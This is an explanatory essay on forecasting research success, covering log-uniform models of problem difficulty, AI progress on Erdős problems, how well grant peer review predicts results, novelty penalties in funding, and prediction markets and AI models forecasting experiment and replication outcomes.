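Cotton-Barratt measures the counterfactual value of a dollar by how much sooner it brings the solution. If a field spends R dollars in the year it succeeds, an extra dollar spent earlier brings success forward by about 1/R years.

To add this up, he assumes that spending grows at a constant rate f and that other funders won't react to the extra dollar. Let p be the chance of a solution by the time total spending has risen from z to y. With a log-uniform prior, the chance of success is then the same each year, about p × f ÷ ln(y/z). The benefit of an extra dollar shrinks as the field grows, because it pays for an ever smaller fraction of a year's work. Adding up all the years gives approximately

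value of an extra dollar = B × (1/R) × p ÷ ln(y/z)

where B is the value of having the solution a year sooner and R is now this year's spending. These factors match the three that some charity evaluators already used informally, which are the scale of a problem, how neglected it is and how tractable it is.

For fusion power, Cotton-Barratt guessed that the world spends $5 billion a year, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level. The formula gives about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar. If it took 10,000 times the present total to reach that 50% chance, the benefit would fall only to about $11. The guesses for the value of a solution and the chance of success matter much more, because halving either one halves the result.

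Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that problems differ less in tractability than people suppose. He takes a 10% chance of success per doubling of effort as typical. A problem ten times more tractable would be certain to be solved by the next doubling. One ten times less tractable would need about a thousand times the effort for a 10% chance, and he thinks few solvable problems are that intractable. He makes an exception for problems like teleportation, which may be impossible and which nobody knows how to approach.

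When a solution is useful only before a deadline, extra work should be judged by its chance of making the difference between meeting and missing that deadline, rather than by how much sooner the solution arrives. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) applies the log-uniform model to this case. Suppose that others will spend 1,000 units before the deadline and a funder can add 100. If the difficulty could be anywhere from 10 to 10,000, the extra work has only a 1.4% chance of making the difference. If the range is 500 to 2,000, the chance is 7%. A funder who assumed a difficulty of exactly 1,050 would think her contribution was certain to make the difference. In a reply to finm, Cotton-Barratt pointed out that a single guess can also mislead in the other direction. If she assumed 3,000, she would think her contribution was useless.

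### When the forecaster knows more than the model

The log-uniform model is meant for people who know very little, and it is misleading if they ignore what they do know, such as the minimum effort a project needs. A project that includes 1,000 units of routine work can't succeed within the first 999. In a comment on Kwa's essay, Cotton-Barratt gave the example of a COVID vaccine. The model would have assigned the same chance of success to raising total spending from $1 million to $2 million as to raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion, but only the second increase gave a real chance of vaccinating billions of people.

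The effort needed may also have a known maximum. If a slow but reliable method would take 100,000 units, researchers can fall back on it, so much of the probability belongs at 100,000.

Researchers can also often tell when they are not close to success. Cotton-Barratt points out that spending another $100 on fusion today will not produce a working power plant today. He thinks this matters less than it seems, because extra work is valuable mostly for bringing forward a solution that may be years away. But a forecaster predicting whether a milestone will arrive within two years should take such evidence seriously. Davidson accepts that his method overestimates the chance of near-term success for the same reason.

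The limits x and y are guesses. In the example, lowering y from 10,000 to 1,000 raises the chance of success in the next 100 units from 15% to 30%, and raising it to a million lowers the chance to 7.5%. A thousandfold disagreement about the upper limit therefore changes the answer by a factor of four. That is tolerable for a rough comparison of projects, but it could easily decide whether a single project looks worth funding. The lower limit matters again if the problem may be impossible. If x is 1 instead of 10, a solvable problem was more likely to be solved within the first 100 units, so failure is stronger evidence of impossibility, and the chance of success in the next 100 units drops from 6% to 5%.

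### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematics has unusually good records for testing these models, because mathematicians usually know when a conjecture was posed and when it was settled. In 2010, two writers in *New Scientist* used 18 solved problems to estimate a roughly 50% chance that P versus NP would be settled by 2024. Readers objected that the sample left out every problem still open. If half of all conjectures are settled within 50 years and the rest never are, looking only at the solved ones will make the typical wait seem far too short.

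Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures listed on Wikipedia, 60 settled and 84 open. They could not reject a simple model in which each open conjecture has about a 1% chance of being settled each year, an average wait of about 100 years. This yearly chance is a hazard rate, the chance of success in the next period given that nobody has succeeded yet.

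They put the chance of an answer to P versus NP by 2024 at 41%, which looks like a mistake. At 1% a year, a problem that was still open in 2012 has about an 11% chance of being solved in the next twelve years. The 41% matches the chance over the 53 years from 1971, when the problem was posed, so it appears to include four decades in which the problem had already gone unsolved.

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports a similar exercise by AI Impacts, which counted each open conjecture as having lasted at least until now. Half of the conjectures were resolved within 117 years, which implies a hazard rate of about 0.6% a year, or 1 in 170. Davidson used this as one of his reference classes. The two studies' estimates differ by almost a factor of two, even though both drew on Wikipedia.

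Both probably make conjectures look harder than they are, because people tend to remember the ones that stayed open for a long time. Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list was missing many conjectures that were settled within a few years or decades. They also warned that the growing number of mathematicians obscures the true pattern, and concluded that the data were too poor for a firm answer.

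Because of this growth, a constant yearly rate is consistent with logarithmic returns, where each doubling of total effort brings the same chance of success. If mathematical effort grows by 2% a year, total effort doubles about every 35 years, and a hazard rate of 0.6% a year amounts to a 19% chance per doubling. If effort grows by 4% a year, the chance per doubling is about 10%. When effort grows steadily, we can't tell from past records whether the chance is fixed per year or per doubling, and the same problem arises in distinguishing Moore's law from Wright's law.

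### When AI joins the search

The two kinds of rate give very different forecasts when effort suddenly jumps. In the earlier problem, with 100 units of failed effort and an upper limit of 10,000, if mathematicians add their usual 2 units next year, the chance of success that year is ln 1.02 ÷ ln 100, or about 0.4%. If AI systems add another 100 units within that year, the chance is 15%. A forecaster who relied on the yearly rate would underestimate the chance by a factor of 35.

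The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions of very uneven difficulty. Thomas Bloom, one of the two people behind *FrontierMath Erdős*, keeps a list of them online, and problems on it have been marked as solved more quickly since late 2025. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" in the 20 months to August 2025, or between five and six a month. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the 1,105 problems on the list were open and 420 were solved, according to Sawhney and Sellke in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). By the beginning of August 2026, 565 were solved, an increase of about 16 a month.

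The comparison is rough. Bloom added more than a hundred problems in the meantime, some of which may already have had solutions, and some problems changed status because someone found an old proof in the literature. But mathematicians' use of AI certainly rose quickly. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined 32,944 mathematics papers. The share whose authors reported using AI for a substantive part of the mathematics rose from 1.4% in March 2026 to 14% in August. These papers dealt with 717 named open problems, and their authors described 510 as fully resolved. A few of the 717 aren't open problems, such as the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948.

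The log-uniform model also helps explain which problems AI solved. Suppose an AI system adds 10 units of effort to every problem on a list. It has a 10% chance of solving a problem on which people have already spent 10 units, but only about a 0.4% chance if they have spent 1,000. Adamczewski and Bloom note that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were indeed obscure and forgotten, and that their solutions were simple variations on known techniques.

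A list of solved problems can't show how AI would do on the others, because it is "a numerator without a denominator". To measure that, Bloom picked 68 of the most interesting and difficult problems still open in August 2026, and five AI models could each spend up to $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four models solved none. Google DeepMind had earlier tried 353 less carefully chosen statements and settled nine, at a few hundred dollars each. Those nine covered seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved.

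Some famous problems were also solved, however, and the amount of effort spent on them doesn't fully explain why. Erdős posed his unit distance problem, about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane, in 1946. Many mathematicians had worked on it before an OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Cotton-Barratt's model counts all effort equally and assumes that difficulty is fixed. But a new method can make a problem easier, and nobody knows how many years of a mathematician's work equal an hour of an AI model's time.

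Extending the 2026 rate of solutions into the future would be equally unsafe. The problems still open in August were those AI had failed to solve in a year of attempts, so they were probably harder on average than those open a year before. But $300 is very little compared with what an AI company can spend on a problem it cares about, and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts followed in October.

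## Can expert reviewers tell which proposals will succeed?

Models of unknown difficulty leave out who is working on a problem and how. Funders usually know both because applicants describe their plans, which the funder asks other experts to score. This process, called peer review, decides more than 95% of academic funding for medical research, according to *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026). Its predictive validity is the correlation between the scores and how well the research turns out, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means the scores are no better than drawing lots.

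### Scores and results at NIH

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha ran the largest test, following 137,215 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2008. Committees of scientists had scored each application, and NIH had given it a percentile rank against the others, with lower numbers being better. Li and Agha counted the papers that came out of each grant within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and the patents that drew on the work.

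Among grants that the same committee scored in the same year, those that scored ten percentile points worse produced 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents, after adjusting for the applicant's earlier papers, grants, experience and university. The reviewers had therefore noticed something that wasn't on the applicant's CV. Scores were most informative about the biggest successes, since grants that scored ten points worse produced 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%.

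Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants that had scored 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these, the score explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. Given one random grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, someone using the scores would pick the more-cited grant about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations. Fang and his co-authors suggested that reviewers should identify only the best fifth of applications and leave the choice among them to a lottery or to the agency's priorities.

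The two papers are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. In Fang and colleagues' own figures, each percentile point was worth 9.6 citations, so ten points were worth 96. That is a large difference when the average grant in the full sample had 291. But the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, was 574. A difference of 96 is clear in an average over thousands of grants and almost invisible when comparing two. (Some of the 96 may also be an accident of timing, because papers were attracting more citations over the same years in which NIH was becoming stricter.)

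### The applications that nobody can follow up

Both analyses covered only grants that NIH had funded. Rejected applicants often drop the project, and those who continue need other money, so there is no fair way to tell how their proposals would have turned out with NIH funding. Looking only at funded grants makes reviewers seem worse at predicting success than they are. Similarly, height is a poor predictor of scoring among professional basketball players, even though it strongly affects who becomes one.

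The size of this effect can be estimated. Suppose that scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r across all applications. If the funder sees outcomes only for the best-scored applications, the correlation among those is

r√v ÷ √(1 − r² + r²v)

where v is the share of the variation in scores that remains after the cut. For the top fifth, v is about 0.22. A true correlation of 0.3 then appears as 0.15, and 0.6 appears as 0.33. Fang and his co-authors' result amounts to a correlation of 0.09, which would mean about 0.19 among all applications. The real figure could be lower, because the formula assumes that scores are equally informative at every level. Li and Agha found that they were most informative near the top and gave no help in avoiding papers that hardly anyone cited.

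Citations are also an imperfect measure of success. If citations correlated at only 0.5 with a project's true value, and their errors were unrelated to reviewers' scores, a correlation of 0.19 between scores and citations would imply a correlation of 0.38 between scores and value. But the errors may well be related to the scores. If reviewers and later authors favour the same fashionable methods, citations will overstate how well reviewers predict value.

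### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers can't predict much if they give the same proposal very different scores. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 scientists review 25 applications in a close copy of the NIH process. The researchers found no agreement among reviewers about quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. In *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Hamilton (2018) reports that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

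Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer together but didn't produce agreement between panels. Carnes and Pier's *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017), a set of slides from the same project, measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them.

However, all 25 applications had been good enough for NIH to fund, so the narrow range of quality matters here too. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee studied 72 biomedical applications from across the full range of quality, each with three reviewers, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications. A single reviewer's reliability was 0.37 to 0.43 over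 the whole set, but it often fell to zero when they kept only the best applications. *When zero may not be zero* later made the same argument with NIH's own data.

Reviewers can often agree on which proposals are weak. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81 to 82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33 to 35% of the top-scoring ones. A funder that rejects nine applications in ten has to choose among the top-scoring ones, where reviewers agree least.

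Agreement is also low when weaker applications are included. In an experiment with 48 NIH applications, half of which NIH had rejected, 412 scientists still agreed little about their merit. Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that the reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging several reviews helps, and if one review has reliability ρ, the average of k independent reviews has

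kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

At the Research Council of Norway, ρ was 0.23 and applications had about 3.5 reviews each, which gives a reliability of about 0.5. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for "good" reliability, would take 11 reviewers per application.

Choosing different reviewers would probably not help much. Correcting for each reviewer's general harshness or leniency would have reduced disagreement in the Norwegian data by only about 1.5%. Reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge disagreed roughly 15% more than others, perhaps because they found more points to dispute. Some disagreement is useful, since reviewers who all think alike will miss the same things.

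Similar scores don't guarantee reliability either. One of the Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam, had the least disagreement between reviewers but the lowest reliability. Its reviewers gave nearly every application a similar score, so even small differences of opinion could change the ranking.

### What a weak score is worth

Suppose that a funder can support one application in ten and picks those with the best scores. On a bell curve, the top tenth of scores average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. If scores have a correlation of r with outcomes, only a fraction r of that advantage carries over, so the chosen projects' outcomes average

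1.755 × r

standard deviations above those of the average application. At r = 0.3 that is about 0.5, and at r = 0.6 it is about 1.05. With the rough estimate of 0.19 for NIH, it is about 0.33.

Even when review scores are useful, a funder will still back many disappointing projects and reject many good proposals. If the correlation between scores and outcomes is r = 0.3, about 29% of the chosen projects would do worse than the average application. That share falls to about 10% at r = 0.6.

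Reviewing is more valuable when outcomes vary widely. In Fang and colleagues' data, the top tenth of grants scored about 8.5 points better than the average grant. Each point corresponded to 9.6 more citations, so choosing these grants instead of a random tenth would add roughly 80 citations per grant, even though the score explained only 1% of the variation. Most of the value of research probably comes from a few projects, so a small improvement in the odds of finding them could justify a lot of reviewing.

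Adding reviewers would raise r, but not by much. Averaging more scores makes the average more reliable, and r increases in proportion to the square root of reliability. Raising reliability from 0.5 to 0.75 would therefore raise r from 0.30 to about 0.37, and the gain from choosing the top tenth of proposals from 0.53 to 0.64 standard deviations. In the Norwegian example, this would take three times as many reviews. The extra reviews might be worthwhile for a $20 million programme but not for a small grant, especially as the reviewers could be doing research instead.

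### Better judgement or more attempts?

A funder could also invite more applications and be choosier. The table gives the average advantage of the chosen projects, in standard deviations:

| Share of applications chosen | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.34 | 1.01 | 2.02 |

Doubling the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 is worth slightly more than having a hundred times as many applications to choose from.

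Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, used the same reasoning to explain why new drugs became more expensive to develop even though companies could test far more candidates. Between 1950 and 2010, the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold after inflation. Over the same period, chemists learned to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster.

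In their model, every candidate has a result on a laboratory test and a true outcome in patients, and predictive validity is the correlation between the two. The company takes forward the candidates with the best test results. If one candidate in 100 would work, the test has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, and the company picks the best one in 1,000, about 14% of its picks will work. If it tests ten times as many candidates and picks the best one in 10,000, this rises to about 21%. If it keeps the original number and improves the correlation to 0.5, it rises to about 23%.

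Raising the correlation between test results and actual success by 0.1 can help more than running ten times as many tests, although most people in drug discovery would consider that improvement small or be unable to detect it. More testing helps most when the test is already good and successes are very rare. If the test is poor, more testing mostly gives a drug company more candidates that do well on the test but may not work as drugs.

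Using a more accurate test often works better than adding more tests. Scannell and Bosley compared a single test that had a 0.9 correlation with the outcome to a series of three tests that each had a 0.6 correlation, with the top tenth of candidates passing each test. Finding each real success took 14 candidates with the single test and 70 with the series. Adding a second test can even make the choice worse if it mostly repeats the first and has little connection with the outcome. For the same reason, additional reviewers add little information if they all rely on an applicant's list of publications.

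The model shows that falling validity could have raised the cost of drugs, but not that it did, because companies have never measured most of these correlations. Scannell and Bosley suggest that good laboratory models of a disease fall out of use because they lead to good treatments, and researchers then move on to diseases with worse models.

### Do reviewers penalise new ideas?

Even scores that correlate fairly well with outcomes could be biased in a consistent direction. In 2022 Chiara Franzoni, Paula Stephan and Reinhilde Veugelers argued that research funding had become too averse to risk. Their main example was research on mRNA vaccines, whose pioneers had struggled for years to find support. This is another example chosen because the research succeeded, but there is also some systematic evidence.

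Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a medical school's competition for ideas about hormone-related disease. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers about 15 of the 150 proposals, with the names removed, and asked them to score each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10. To measure novelty, they counted how many pairs of each proposal's standard subject keywords had never appeared together in a published paper.

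Boudreau and colleagues estimated that, other things being equal, the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points lower than the least novel. A little novelty raised the score, and the penalty came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Evaluators also scored the proposals closest to their own field about a point lower than those farthest from it, probably because they could see more of the flaws. The finding about closeness is firmer because the study assigned proposals to evaluators at random but couldn't randomize novelty. Boudreau and colleagues accept that highly novel proposals may have been worse bets on average.

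*Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) reviews newer studies, most of which reach the same conclusion. Azoulay and Greenblatt found in 2025 that NIH grants whose first results reflected more risk-taking were 4 to 9.5% less likely to be renewed. Another 2025 study found that applicants who had published highly novel papers were less likely to win grants from the European Research Council, which was set up to fund risky work. The penalty was largest for early-career scientists, except those at leading institutions.

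A 2026 study of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, suggests that the penalty for novelty may arise at the panel stage. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. But after the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than others with the same scores, when the average success rate was 21.4%. Boudreau and his co-authors found that individual reviewers already gave novel proposals lower scores, so the penalty may arise at different stages in different places.

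Panels may prefer proposals that nobody objects to. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) argue in *Choose Your Moments* that averaging scores has a similar effect, because novel ideas are less likely to get high ratings from everyone. *A retrospective analysis of the peer review* covers 50,727 applications to an EU fellowship and training scheme. Proposals on which the reviewers closely agreed ended with an average score of 85.1, while those on which all three clearly differed averaged 70.3. Part of that gap is arithmetic, because three scores out of 100 that are each more than ten points from the others can't average 90 or more.

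The scoring form can also hide the value of a risky project. Suppose one project has a 5% chance of a result worth 100, and another has a 90% chance of a result worth 4. The first has the higher expected value, 5 against 3.6. A reviewer who must give a single score for "impact" may rate both low, and the funder then never learns that the first might have produced something exceptional. Franzoni and Veugelers add that reviewers give a proposal's methods about twice as much weight as its potential impact, which puts early-stage ideas at a disadvantage.

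None of this proves that funders are making a mistake. Novel proposals aren't necessarily promising, as Franzoni and Veugelers acknowledge, and many deserve to fail. One study they cite found that papers with unusual combinations of references had more citations on average and were more likely to be either hits or flops, but it could only count projects that led to a paper. Another found that research has less impact the further scientists move from their earlier work. Li and Agha found that scores were best at predicting the most-cited papers, which suggests that reviewers can recognise exceptional work, at least among the grants that NIH funded. In a sample of 227 funded biomedical applications, *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* found no sign that the ones that divided reviewers did better.

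A better test is how unusual proposals perform once funded. If reviewers hold them to a higher standard, those that get through should do better than other funded projects. Some evidence of this comes from Britain's engineering research council, where interdisciplinary teams were less likely to win grants but tended to be more successful when they did. Even this isn't conclusive, because a change in the rules would affect proposals near the funding cutoff, which may differ from the average funded project.

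The penalty on novel proposals may have only a modest direct effect. Even if Novo Nordisk's penalty were entirely a mistake, removing it would mean funding only 15 to 20 more of every 1,000 such proposals. The penalty could have a larger effect on what scientists propose. Early-career applicants rejected by the European Research Council went on to publish less highly novel work. Franzoni and Veugelers interpret this as preparation for reapplying with safer proposals.

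## Can prediction markets and AI models forecast research results?

Grant reviewers judge whole projects, and the outcomes can take a decade to become clear. A single experiment is easier to score because the result usually arrives within months and a fixed rule can decide whether it counts as a success. Researchers have therefore tested how well people, and more recently AI models, forecast science by asking them to predict the results of single experiments.

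### Betting on replications

Most of the human forecasts are about replications, in which a new team repeats a published experiment with new participants. Before the results come in, other researchers bet on them in a prediction market. They trade contracts that pay, say, 100 points if the replication succeeds and nothing if it fails. A trader who gives success a 70% chance values a contract at 70 points, so she will buy at 50, which pushes the price up. Once nobody wants to trade at the current price, that price is roughly the traders' joint estimate of the probability of success.

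These markets are small, so a computer program takes the other side of every trade. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, give the pricing formula for theirs:

price = 100 × e^(s/b) ÷ (e^(s/b) + 1)

Here s is the number of contracts the program has sold so far, minus any it has bought back, and b, which was set to 50, controls how quickly the price moves. The price starts at 50, and our trader can buy about 42 contracts before it reaches 70. They cost her about 2,550 points, and if she is right about the 70%, she should expect to get back about 2,970. Each trader had 10,000 points, worth $25. The price only approximates a probability, because it depends on how much people stake as well as on what they believe. For example, a trader who has run out of points can't correct a price she thinks is wrong.

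*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four sets of prediction markets on whether research findings would replicate. Anna Dreber and colleagues ran the first, on psychology experiments. Colin Camerer and colleagues ran two, one on economics experiments and one on social science published in *Nature* and *Science*. Eskil Forsell and colleagues ran the other, on a second psychology project. A market counts as right if its final price was at least 50 and the finding replicated, or below 50 and it didn't. Before trading, the traders also gave their own probabilities of replication in a survey.

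| Replications | Findings | Replicated | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber) | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Economics (Camerer) | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology (Forsell) | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| *Nature* and *Science* (Camerer) | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

In economics, someone who predicted that every finding would replicate would have done as well as the market. The traders were also too optimistic overall, with an average price of 63 when only 49% of the findings replicated. Their predictions of failure were more reliable than their predictions of success. Only three of the 31 findings priced below 50 replicated, while about a third of the others failed.

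Much of what the traders knew may have come from the original papers. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, and the rest 28%. These figures imply that predicting replication from this cutoff alone would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the markets. The prices were more finely graded, and their correlation with the outcomes was 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the p-value rule. But in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, opening prices based only on p-values were right 76% of the time, and prices after trading were right 69% of the time.

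Later tests have given similar results. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between prices and outcomes. Traders again expected too many successes, predicting 70% when 57% of the findings replicated. The US Defense Department's research agency funded the largest project, SCORE. SCORE's teams tried to replicate findings from 164 papers and succeeded with 49%, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). People also forecast the replicability of 3,000 papers for the project, but Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, could check the forecasts against only 37 replications. Markets were right 73%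 of the time and discussion groups 68%. The Center's announcement gives 76% and 78%, the best results from several ways of combining the forecasts.

### Forecasts of new experiments

Funders usually want to know about research that nobody has done yet, so there is no earlier p-value on which to base a forecast. Viganola and colleagues ran markets on 22 hypotheses that a research team was about to test for the first time using an online game about innovation. Neither the markets nor a survey predicted the results well. The study had only 39 traders and 22 outcomes, so it could easily have missed a modest ability to forecast.

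Other work on new experiments is more encouraging. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked academics how hard people would work at a dull online task under 15 incentives. The average of their forecasts was close to the actual results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Senior and highly cited academics did no better than others. Non-experts were worse at predicting the amount of effort, but they ranked the incentives about as well as the experts.

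Cancer researchers did much worse at predicting replications of mouse experiments. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017), Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman asked 138 of them about six studies. On average, they gave a 75% chance that a replication would find a statistically significant effect, as the original had. None of the five replications with known results did. If each had an independent 75% chance of success, the probability of all five failing would be about one in a thousand. The researchers' Brier score on these questions was 0.55, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" every time.

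Researchers did slightly worse on studies close to their own specialism (0.61) than on others (0.52), and the more confident they were, the less accurate they tended to be. Those with the strongest publication records were less hopeful and so more accurate. Five failures are too few to measure anyone's skill, since an expert who was pessimistic about every study would have appeared highly skilled. Critics argued that some replications did not follow the original methods closely enough, and two were too unclear to interpret. The researchers may therefore have overrated the original findings, or underrated how hard it is to repeat a delicate experiment in another laboratory.

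### Automated forecasts of replications

Human assessment is slow and expensive, so SCORE also paid three teams to build automated systems. Rajtmajer and colleagues report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the systems learned to imitate expert judgements to some extent but could not predict which claims would replicate.

The Center for Open Science then held a public contest in three rounds. In the first, none of the ten teams beat a Brier score of 0.25. After the organisers released the first round's outcomes for training, all 15 teams in the second round beat that score. In the second round, 78% of the claims that the teams' systems rated most likely to replicate did so, compared with 33% of those rated least likely. Only eight of 15 teams beat 0.25 in the third round, which used just 41 claims from a different replication project. The Center wants to see scores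 consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on such systems.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

AI models have done best at a narrower task. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested a system on pairs of methods with the same aim, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety rules. Given a description of each method, the system had to predict which had done better on most of the benchmarks in a published comparison. The system was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with extra training on 6,000 earlier pairs, plus a tool that searched for related papers and summarised them.

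On the full test set of 1,585 pairs, the system was right 77% of the time. To compare it with people, Wen and colleagues had five researchers judge each of 45 pairs about language models, with each researcher spending about nine minutes on a pair. The majority of the five was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), which is about chance, and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The best researcher on each topic, picked with hindsight, would have got 27 right. With so few pairs, the system's true rate on questions like these could plausibly be between 50% and 78%. The full set provides much stronger evidence that the system beats guessing.

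Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 did similarly or slightly better. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and gave credit only if both answers were right, so a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. Their description of these results as no better than random guessing is therefore a little harsh.

A system like this can look good if it has already seen the answers. Wen and colleagues took several precautions:

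- In every test pair, at least one idea appeared after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search tool could find only papers from before that date.
- They told the model that wrote the descriptions to leave out all results.
- They added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which made little difference to accuracy.
- They had an AI model suggest hundreds of superficial clues, such as a more mathematical style, and kept 289 for testing. On pairs where a clue pointed to the wrong idea, average accuracy was still 68.5%.

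The system also got 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%) from unpublished work right, where the answers could not have leaked. This is weak evidence of skill because the sample is small and every pair compared a new idea with an existing method, so always choosing the same side might also have done well.

In a follow-up with much smaller models, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards and trained Qwen3-8B, an open model that can run on a single good graphics card. It reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no special training. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea with the pair shown in either order.

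That test was easier than it sounds because the training and test ideas came from the same years, so the model could have learned which kinds of method were doing well at the time. On 705 newer pairs from outside language research, the best versions scored only 46 to 49%, about level with GPT-5. On the test set from Wen and colleagues, the best version scored 67.5%. Mule and colleagues compare this with GPT-4.1's 51.4% before training, but GPT-4.1 scored 77% after training. The version that did best on both outside tests also gave poor reasons for its choices, sometimes preferring an idea for being "more recent" when neither description had a date.

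### Predicting what an experiment will find

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, with 405 questions drawn from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Each question describes an experiment and asks for the result, as a multiple-choice answer, a number or an explanation. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3, were tested without web access. The models were right 14 to 26% of the time and human specialists about 20%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions and getting everything else wrong would score roughly 10 to 13%.

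The specialists' one large advantage was that they could judge better than the models which results they could predict. Specialists and models both rated, from 1 to 5, how predictable each result was without doing the experiment. The specialists were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated 1, and about 80% of the time on those they rated 5. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

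This difference matters more to a laboratory than the averages do. Suppose a specialist sorts the questions into an unpredictable pile, where she is right 5% of the time, and a predictable pile, where she is right 80% of the time. If she is right 20% of the time overall, one question in five is in the predictable pile, and the laboratory could skip or postpone that fifth of its experiments. A model with the same average would not save the laboratory any experiments if nothing indicated which of its answers to trust. The models did better on the questions that the specialists rated as predictable, so a specialist could choose the questions and a model could answer them.

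Giving the models background facts chosen by experts raised their accuracy by about three percentage points. Most models did worse when they had to write their own background notes first.

### Predicting whether and when

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test based on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. For many of these advances, models have to identify which of four approaches made the advance possible, and predict whether it would happen by a given date and when. The table shows results for advances made after each model's training data ended. Guessing would score 25% on the approach and 50% on whether the advance would happen by the given date.

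| Model | Right approach | Whether it would happen | Typical (median) error in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 49% | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 53% | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 59% | 48% | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 52% | 26 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 53% | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | 43% | 45% | 4 months late |

GPT-5.4 was good at recognising the right approach but not at proposing it. A second AI model scored its proposed methods only 3.3 out of 10 for how well they matched the real solution.

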